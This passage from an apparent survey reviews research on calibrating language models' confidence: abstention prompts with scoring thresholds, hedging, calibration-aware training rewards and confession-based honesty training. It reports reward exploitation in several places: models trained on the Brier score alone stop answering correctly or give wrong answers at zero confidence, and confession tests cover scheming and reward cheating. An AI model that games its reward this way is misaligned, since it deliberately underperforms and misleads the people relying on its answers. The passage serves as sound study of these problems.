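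| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with two-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models scored higher when the question included the rule. Kalai and colleagues also found that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the two-answer check, all four had negative scores at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at the first threshold, and fewer than 90% at the second, so they still answered too many questions they got wrong.

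Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence. A model that overestimates its chance of being right will answer too often even if it applies the threshold perfectly. But a model with good estimates could get the same score if it gives little weight to the threshold, so the score alone isn't enough to tell poor estimates from poor use of the threshold. The experiment used each model's default settings and was mainly meant to test whether this way of scoring would encourage developers to adopt the two-answer check.

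Instructions can almost eliminate abstention. GPT-5-mini had left most SimpleQA questions unanswered, but it declined only 1.5% of them when the researchers told it never to abstain. Its errors rose to 76.7% of all questions, and only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, so the model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

### Confidence, payoffs and norms in one prompt

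*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines three elements in one prompt. The model has to state its confidence along with its answer. The prompt announces 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also lists five general norms for the model: to be truthful, humble, responsible and clear, and to make no assumptions without evidence.

With these payoffs, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, that is, when p > 0.7.

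Zong and colleagues used a two-stage test to check whether a model abstained on the right questions. The model could first answer or abstain. Whenever it abstained, they made it give its best guess and graded that guess to see how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

The main test used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini. For the third row, the researchers kept the answers with the highest stated confidence, taking the same number of answers as the I-CALM prompt had produced.

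| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answers given | Errors withheld | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

The "I don't know" instruction gave the lowest error rate but lost more than half of the correct answers. I-CALM kept far more of them, but at the same coverage it did slightly worse than the threshold on stated confidence. The effect of the "I don't know" instruction varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, while the small open model Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%.

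Zong and colleagues add the last two columns and subtract 1 to measure how well a model chooses which answers to withhold. Withholding answers at random gives about 0, and withholding exactly the wrong ones gives 1. On this measure, I-CALM beat the confidence threshold by an average of 28.7% over three models, but the results varied widely. I-CALM was 8% worse for GPT-5 mini, 16% better for Gemini and 78% better for Llama. Without Llama, the average gain would be about 4%.

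I-CALM also does poorly by its own announced payoffs. For every 100 questions, GPT-5 mini gave about 36 correct answers and 20 wrong ones and declined 44, which earns 34 points. Declining all 100 would have earned 40. Answering earns more than declining only if more than 70% of the answers are right, and under I-CALM only 64% were. The plain "I don't know" instruction would have earned about 45, even though it announced no payoffs.

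Each part of the prompt contributed something for GPT-5 mini. Without the payoffs, the model answered 76% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Without the norms, it answered 68%, with 42% wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25%, with 26% wrong, and withheld many correct answers. For Gemini and Llama, adding the norms improved the choice of what to withhold more than adding the reward for abstaining did. Zong and colleagues also compared the full prompt with two simpler versions, one that left out the norms and one that also left out the reward for abstaining. The full prompt was best in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set.

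However, the model did not use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. In a separate test on GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 should have made it answer only when it was more than 99% sure. Instead, the share of its answers that were wrong went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the abstention reward from 0.4 points to 40 reduced that share to 28.5%. The model still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right, even though a correct answer earned 1 point and an abstention earned 40.

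### More refusals without a threshold

A model that abstains more when given a scoring rule may be applying the rule or just responding to the mention of abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these effects by varying two parts of the prompt independently. One was the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, with different thresholds. The other was a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

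The main experiment used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. All 12 versions received the same 500 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Moon also tested some larger models. The table shows how often the models abstained.

| | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12, without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
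| Average of the 12, with the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the extra line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion), with the extra line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B, with the extra line | 90% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention, lowering it by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise it. Someone who tested only one threshold could have concluded from the jump to 91% that the models were following the rule.

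Moon's design can detect a failure to follow the rule without measuring what the model believes. Suppose a model has a fixed estimate, accurate or not, of its chance of being right on each question. If it follows the rule, it may decline more questions as the threshold rises, but it will never answer a question it declined at a lower threshold. Without the extra line, models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and one version of a model did so on 40%. Moon notes that stating a threshold might itself change the model's estimates, which the test can't rule out.

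With the extra line, such reversals were rare because the models declined nearly everything. A model would be expected to do this if it followed the rule but rated almost every answer it could give as less than 50% likely to be right. The released version of OLMo 3, one of the four models, declined 483 of the 500 questions. When it had to answer those 483, it was right 32% of the time, so declining was reasonable on average but lost many correct answers. The models' P(True) scores contained enough information to do better. After Moon recalibrated these scores on marked answers and applied the threshold in outside software, the 12 versions could answer an average of 46% of the questions at t = 0.5, and 71% of those answers were correct.

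Changes in wording also mattered more than the threshold. Every prompt in the next table except the last included a threshold of 0.75.

| Wording | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Points for correct answers and penalties for errors | 24% |
| "I don't know" earns 0.75 points | 35% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Original rule, with a request for a short reply | 9% |
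| Say "I don't know" if you do not know, with no threshold | 55% |

A small model might fail to follow the rule because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. To test this, Moon gave the model its own answer, the probability that this answer was correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain. Moon measured the response on a scale where 0 means that the threshold has no effect and 1 means that the model switches between answering and abstaining exactly where the rule requires. The 12 versions averaged 0.04. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18. Some of the models can therefore compare the probability with the threshold to a limited extent, but they hardly do so when the prompt includes a question and answer.

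These results do not transfer directly to the strongest chatbots, because the 12 versions are small and closely related, and the questions were all short and factual. The extra line also both named a way to abstain and restricted the form of the reply. Average abstention was already 93% at the lowest threshold, which left little room for an increase. However, raising the threshold to 0.9 also had little effect on models that abstained much less, such as Phi-4.

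Larger models seem to do better at some of this. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability, and the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 when it had the probability, much higher than the small models. But its abstention on real questions rose by only about 3 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, so its ability to use a supplied number did not carry over to its own answers. Moon also cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which leading models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps.

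### Does confidence affect the decision to abstain?

A model can ignore a stated threshold and still decline the questions it is least sure about. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* with 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to four-option multiple choice. GPT-4o first had to answer every question, and the researchers computed its confidence from the token probabilities. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one, and advised the model to play safe.

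The confidence measured in the first round predicted abstention in the second much better than the question's difficulty, its subject or how easily a search could find relevant text did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, so it behaved as if it had a threshold of its own. The threshold was gradual, since 10 points more confidence reduced the probability of abstaining by only about 12 points.

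A soft threshold can remove more correct answers than errors. Errors fell from 363 to 134, but correct answers fell from 637 to 300, and accuracy among the answers the model gave rose only from 64% to 69%. This happened even though the model's first-round confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the questions used for calibration.

To test whether confidence affects abstention or is only correlated with it, Kumaran and colleagues also steered the internal activity of the open model Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered towards high confidence. Accuracy among the answers given fell only from 59% to 54%. The researchers estimate that about 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

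The 67% figure needs some caution because the researchers measured the shift in confidence partly by the probability of the abstention option itself, which is very close to measuring the choice they wanted to explain. They also found the steering direction by comparing questions on which the best answer was far ahead of the abstention option with questions on which it was only slightly ahead. The experiment clearly shows that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that this is a general sense of confidence rather than a tendency to choose the fifth option.

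In the last part of the study, Kumaran and colleagues stated confidence thresholds from 0 to 100% in the prompt. The models abstained more as the threshold rose and when their confidence was low. But Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Even a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so under the stated rule GPT-4o should have answered every question.

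The wording of the prompt also mattered. The prompt written for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one in the main experiment. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of the 20 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of the questions. A developer therefore has to retest a prompt when moving it to another model.

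### Asking for hedges that match the doubt

An abstention gives the user nothing, whereas a hedge such as "probably" lets the model give its answer and signal doubt at the same time. For this to be useful, the strength of the hedge should match the model's own uncertainty. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, call this agreement faithful calibration and measure it in three steps:

1. A second language model splits the response into claims and rates how firmly the response states each one, from 0 to 1.
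2. The original model answers the same question 20 more times. Its confidence in a claim is the share of these answers that agree with the claim.
3. The faithfulness of the response is 1 minus the average gap between firmness and confidence.

Suppose a model writes "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", and the first claim is rated 1 for firmness and the hedged second claim 0.5. If the model repeats the first claim every time and the second 90% of the time, the gaps between firmness and repetition rate are 0 and 0.4. Their average is 0.2, so the faithfulness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The hedge lowers the score because the model was fairly consistent about the date.

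The researchers score a model by averaging over all levels of confidence, weighted equally. A model that states everything with complete firmness would score 0.5, because its gaps range evenly from 0 to 1. The 16 models in the study averaged 0.36 to 0.54 across ten sets of questions when given no instruction about uncertainty. They often sounded entirely certain even when their repeated answers were inconsistent.

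Simple requests to express uncertainty improved scores by at most about 0.2. With the best simple prompt for each question set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the best prompt after seeing the scores. No wording was best for every model. More elaborate prompts, such as those with step-by-step instructions or worked examples, added at most 0.08 to a given model's average.

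Liu and colleagues' own method uses one language model to write instructions for another. A master prompt tells the first model to base the instructions on human metacognition, such as reflecting on how sure one is and including that doubt in the answer. The second model then receives them as standing instructions for every question. They report that this improved faithfulness by up to 61% and that human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time.

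A model can score higher without putting its hedges in the right places. By the same formula, a model that gave every claim a firmness of 0.5 would score 0.75, more than any of the averages for the simple prompts, but a reader couldn't use its hedges to decide which claims to doubt. With the simple prompts, the correlation between a model's average firmness and its average confidence was below 0.25 for 14 of the 16 models, which suggests that much of the improvement came from hedging more in general.

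Faithfulness is also different from accuracy. A model that repeats a popular myth in all 20 answers is fully faithful if it states the myth firmly. Methods designed to make confidence match accuracy can make the wording less faithful. One such method, which asks the model to list relevant facts and reflect on them before answering, lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

### Two sample prompts

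The first prompt states a threshold, a penalty and the exact words for abstaining:

> Answer the question only if there is more than a 75% chance that you are right. Otherwise write "I don't know" and nothing else. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 points, and "I don't know" scores 0.

Someone who adds this to a question can expect more abstentions and fewer errors, but also fewer correct answers. The 75% is not guaranteed, since even the four leading models fell short of it on SimpleQA with a similar rule. The size of the effect depends on the model and the wording, and is hard to predict. Anyone who plans to use the prompt regularly can test it by asking the same batch of questions twice, first with a 50% threshold and a 1-point penalty, then with a 90% threshold and a 9-point penalty. If the number of abstentions hardly changes, the model is responding to the permission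 to abstain and not to the threshold.

The second prompt asks for an answer in every case and leaves the decision about what to do with it to someone else:

> Give your best answer even if you are unsure. On the next line, write the probability that it is correct, as a number from 0 to 100.

This keeps the correct answers that the first prompt would withhold, but it also keeps the errors, so it helps only if a reader or a program acts on the stated confidence. For GPT-5 mini on PopQA, 32% of answers chosen by stated confidence were wrong, compared with 36% when the model chose under I-CALM. The two methods were almost equal for Gemini, and I-CALM was better for Llama, with 52% wrong instead of 57%.

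Stated confidence figures are more useful for comparing answers than as literal probabilities. In tests by Zong and colleagues, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 17 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 39 for Gemini. Moon found that very small models' stated confidence was close to 100% for most answers, so even comparing their answers this way may not help much.

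## Can training make stated confidence match accuracy?

Training can change the model itself, whereas a prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has. To train a model to report its confidence, a developer asks it questions with known answers, has it give an answer and a confidence level for each, and marks the answers. Training then makes the model more likely to give confidence levels that fit the marks. After training, the model can state its confidence on questions that have no answer key. The result depends heavily on exactly what the training rewards, and ordinary post-training tends to reward the wrong thing.

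### How ordinary post-training damages calibration

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It measured their confidence on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, as the probability they gave each option. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat format that ordinary users see added another 2.7 points. With both changes, the ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma. In all six models, stated confidence percentages were also worse calibrated after post-training.

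The models also stated more confidence in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation than when it appeared in the user's part. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. Moving the answer into the user's message therefore improved calibration without any training. However, the models rated all four options for each question, and three of the four were wrong, so almost anything that made an overconfident model less confident would have improved calibration.

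One likely cause of the damage is the reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not those replies are correct.

Another cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers usually give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 this way. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36, even though its reasoning had improved. They show that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability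 on one correct solution to each training problem, and gains nothing by spreading it. This certainty can carry over to new problems that the model gets wrong.

### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a score. Statisticians call the rule proper if a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is proper. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states a confidence q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and q² if it is wrong, so

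expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose training penalizes a model by the squared difference between its stated confidence, q, and the outcome, scored 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70% confidence, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

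Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome rather than its square, the expected penalty for the same answer would be 0.7 − 0.4q, and the model would minimize it by stating 100% confidence. Saadat and Nemzer's scoring, which adds the stated confidence for a correct answer and subtracts it for a wrong one, has the same flaw.

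Each answer in the training data is marked either right or wrong, so the model has to learn a confidence such as 0.7 from many questions that look alike to it. If it gets 70% of them right, reporting 0.7 gives the lowest average penalty under the Brier score. A model that is right 60% of the time overall would be perfectly calibrated if it always reported 0.6, but it could get a better score by reporting higher confidence on questions it is more likely to get right and lower confidence on the rest.

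### Rewards that teach a model to answer wrongly

The Brier score by itself has a loophole when the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. Its best honest answer may carry an expected penalty of 0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

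reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model honestly reports p, its chance of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

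Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested different rewards in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after training. The questions about documents come from HotpotQA, with some source passages removed.

| Reward | Documents, easy | Documents, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
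|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% | 32% | 53% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63% | 20% | 31% | 51% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53% | 10% | 32% | 0% |

When trained with the Brier score alone, the model stopped giving correct answers. Doubling the weight of the Brier score again rewards the model for giving up, but only on questions it will probably get wrong. The expected reward for trying becomes p − 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, and this is negative when p is below 0.5. On the questions about documents, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy ones and by more than half on the hard ones, and the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy showed no such drop on the hard BigMath questions, although the incentive was the same. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly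 when a model will exploit a flawed reward.

They also proved a connection with the penalty of t/(1 − t) points that Kalai and colleagues propose for errors. Imagine scoring one answer at every threshold t from 0 to 1, where a stated confidence above t counts as answering and one below t as abstaining. Any weighted average of these scores is a proper scoring rule, as long as the weights are positive and the average is finite. With the weight 2(1 − t), it gives

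correct answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

Damani and colleagues use exactly this reward, so their training covers all thresholds at once. A developer can choose a threshold later and apply it in software instead of relying on the model to follow one in the prompt.

### How well the combined reward works

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. They tested it on new questions of this type and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

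| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

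After training for correctness only, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying errors (AUROC 0.50). The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by only about one point. On the other sets, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. The model also often gave contradictory answers to the same question in separate attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

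The trained model writes an analysis of its own uncertainty before it states its confidence, but the reward improved its calibration much more than the instruction to write that analysis did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when they told it to leave the analysis out.

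Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. They compared several methods on competition mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the combined reward lowered both calibration error and accuracy. Damani and colleagues proved which behaviour earns the highest reward, but not that training will reach it. According to Ma and colleagues, improving accuracy and improving calibration can conflict during training. If a model is overconfident and its confidence is higher on correct solutions, a change that makes correct solutions more likely also tends to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it.

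Their solution is to reward the reasoning text and the confidence text separately. The target for the confidence also reflects how many attempts at the same problem succeeded, which is a steadier signal than a single right or wrong mark. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, this method matched the accuracy of training for correctness alone and beat the combined reward by 4.3%. It cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

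Models also tend to state only a handful of distinct confidence values, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports. This makes training harder because reinforcement learning can only reward values the model actually produces. A model that nearly always states 95% rarely gets rewarded for stating 40%, even when 40% would score better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a remedy in which the model is trained, before reinforcement learning, on examples whose confidence targets reflect how often it answered each question correctly. This improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods without reducing accuracy.

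### What trained confidence actually follows

A model could reach a low calibration error by learning which subjects it is good at, or by detecting how settled its answer is. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined this with ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions: science with four or ten options, medicine with four, and arithmetic with four or ten. From each set, they held out whole topics, containing about a tenth of the questions, for testing. A model could therefore be tested on ophthalmology after training only on other branches of medicine.

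The models had to estimate their chances before answering and without reasoning in writing. Yax and colleagues took two quantities from the probabilities that the original model gave to the options:

accuracy = probability of the correct option

output consistency = 1 − entropy of the probabilities / ln(number of options)

Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its output consistency is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Confidence that follows consistency will therefore be high in both cases.

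Training adjusted a small set of added weights and a linear probe to minimise the squared difference between the probe's output and the original model's accuracy. The adjusted network could no longer answer questions, so it served only to predict that accuracy.

On held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards, and it improved for every model and every set. However, the 0.04 is based on confidence numbers that the models wrote, while the 0.73 is based on the probe's output. Yax and colleagues chose this comparison because an untrained probe gives arbitrary output. Miao and Ungar had already found that a probe can predict accuracy without any retraining of the network, so some of the gain may come from bypassing the model's written report. Training a probe on the unchanged network would have shown how much.

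On held-out medical topics, the trained confidence of one 9-billion-parameter Qwen model correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, but it did worse than that on many questions because it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its confidence was far too high on many of these questions. On held-out arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

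The arithmetic topics resembled each other much more than the medical or scientific ones did, so Yax and colleagues suspected that similarity to the training questions determined whether confidence followed accuracy or consistency. They tested every trained model on all five sets. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. For models trained on science or medicine, confidence followed consistency on all five sets. Across 38,581 test questions, the less similar in meaning a question was to the nearest training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

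During training, the model also learned to match its stated confidence to the consistency of its answers before it learned to match confidence to accuracy. Only the first ability transferred between subjects. Yax and colleagues compare the second to that of an outside observer who has watched the model succeed and fail on similar questions. No such record exists for an unfamiliar question, so the model's confidence can reflect only how consistent its answer is, and it may give a false answer as consistently as a true one.

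Stated confidence that tracks consistency is still useful, because a competent model is usually right when it keeps giving the same answer. Training can thus capture some of the information from repeated answers in a single estimate, which takes less computation. But on unfamiliar topics, that estimate can miss errors the model makes consistently, just as repeated questioning can. The experiment covered small models that answered without written reasoning, so it doesn't show how far larger reasoning models share this limit.

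### Turning repeated answers into one number

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this compression directly on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and published the plan and success criteria in advance. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of correct answers set the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model to write its most frequent answer followed by the target confidence. Although the title refers to self-consistency, the targets measure how often the model was right, not just how often its answers agreed.

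The planned experiment failed. The AUROC of stated confidence on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The training data excluded every question whose most frequent answer was wrong, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. Almost all the remaining examples had a stated confidence of 95%, so the model learned to give that number.

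Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not planned. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so the gain did not come merely from practising the format. The new model gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% for 992 of 1,000 test questions. It was right on 22% of the answers at 5% and 77% of those at 95%, so it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its stated confidence was far too extreme in both directions. Its accuracy was again only 50%. A probe on the original network, which leaves the answers unchanged, had reached an AUROC of up to 0.837. The repair worked on one small model, and Cacioli describes it as exploratory.

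Other researchers have tried to improve calibration without marked answers. Hedna (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, moves a model's stated confidence towards its own P(True). The method adjusts the model during use, whenever the type of question seems to change. This reduced the ECE of four small models by 56–78%. The quality of P(True) limits the improvement, so a false answer that the model still judges true when it checks will keep its high confidence. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be consistent with themselves, which often requires no outside source of truth. They treat calibration as an exception, because an external source has to mark the model's answers.

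### Training a model to say "I don't know"

A developer can also train a model to abstain when it is unsure, instead of training it to state its confidence as a number. The simplest way is to test the model, replace its answers to the questions it gets wrong with "I don't know", and train it on the edited set. R-Tuning is a well-known method of this kind.

These examples become outdated because they reflect which questions the model could answer when it was tested. Suppose it couldn't give the year a certain bridge opened, so the example trains it to decline. If later training adds that fact, the example now trains it to withhold a correct answer. The same problem arises when a document in the prompt gives the year. Training can also make a model lose facts, and examples that still train it to answer then encourage guessing. A developer who reuses the examples for a new model will have both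 kinds of error from the start.

Reinforcement learning avoids this by checking what the model can answer as training proceeds. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, apply the idea to models that receive five Wikipedia passages with each question. For every question, the model makes a group of attempts, and the software marks those that give an answer. The rewards are

correct answer: 1 − 0.5(1 − c)²

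wrong answer: −1 − 0.5c²

"I don't know": 0.5(2u − 1)

where c is the average token probability of the answer, not a confidence the model states, and u is the estimated probability that the model gets this question right less than half the time. If three attempts give an answer and all are wrong, u is 0.94 and abstaining earns 0.44. If all three are right, abstaining costs 0.44. The reward for the same question changes as the model improves.

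The table shows the results of several methods for two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the number of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions per 100 questions, derived from the published scores and averaged over three sets of questions.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33 / 31 / 36 | 39 / 35 / 25 |
| Reward for correctness only | 54 / 46 / 0 | 55 / 45 / 0 |
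| Fixed "I don't know" examples (R-Tuning) | 31 / 16 / 53 | 36 / 23 / 41 |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 42 / 20 / 37 | 38 / 23 / 39 |
| CalibraRL | 36 / 14 / 50 | 40 / 19 / 41 |

Rewarding only correctness eliminated abstention and left almost half the answers wrong. CalibraRL produced more correct answers and fewer errors than R-Tuning for both models. For Qwen, it was also clearly better than fixed rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors. For Llama, it produced about six fewer errors per 100 questions than fixed rewards, but also about six fewer correct answers, so it mainly made the model more cautious.

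Zhang and colleagues also tried R-Tuning followed by CalibraRL. Of the questions they answered, the models got a smaller share right than with CalibraRL alone, at 60% instead of 69% for Llama and 62% instead of 65% for Qwen. This is consistent with a lasting effect from the stale examples, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Training on fixed examples can do other damage too. Damani and colleagues trained one of their models on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning on mathematics, and its accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 51% without the examples.

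### Honesty training at leading laboratories

System cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's training and tests, treat honesty about uncertainty more broadly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty and fewer hallucinations among the core aims of training. Honesty here includes expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty, but that comparison doesn't show how often it is right when it says it is 80% sure.

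In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Thinking to write a "confession" on request after its main answer, stating whether it had complied with its instructions and policies. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model was not penalized for admitting a fault. The tests covered hallucination as well as ignored instructions, scheming and attempts to cheat the reward. When the main answer concealed a fault, the model often admitted it in the confession, and training made such admissions modestly more common.

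Confessions can reveal hallucinations but are not a way to prevent them, because the training does not reward the model for including fewer in its main answer. They can help when the model has some internal sign that it guessed or made up a source. If the model learned a false date from its training text and repeats it confidently, it will report no error even when it confesses honestly.

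## How many errors can be removed, and how many correct answers are lost?

Withholding answers below a confidence threshold removes errors but also loses some correct answers. The size of the loss depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Even well-calibrated confidence can be much the same for both. Yona and colleagues call the loss a "utility tax". They conjecture that models lack the discrimination to avoid it, and that most progress on factual questions has come from teaching models more facts rather than making them better at recognising what they don't know.

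### A thousand questions

To estimate how many correct answers are lost, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew the confidence of each correct answer from a curve weighted towards high values, Beta(1.8, 1), and that of each wrong answer from one weighted towards low values, Beta(1, 1.3). They chose these curves to resemble confidence profiles that Nakkiran and colleagues had measured in real models. They then adjusted the scores, without changing their order, until confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly. The losses therefore come from the overlap between the two curves, not from poor calibration.

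For a threshold τ on the original scores, the curves give

share of correct answers kept = 1 − τ^1.8

share of wrong answers kept = (1 − τ)^1.3

At τ = 0.71, the system removes 80% of the wrong answers, which cuts errors from 25% to 5%, but it also loses 54% of the correct ones. Yona and colleagues report a similar loss of 52% in their simulated sample, where the confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.71. They estimate a loss of about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

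The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. The table converts the results into counts for 1,000 questions.

| AUROC | Correct answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Correct answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Wrong among answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
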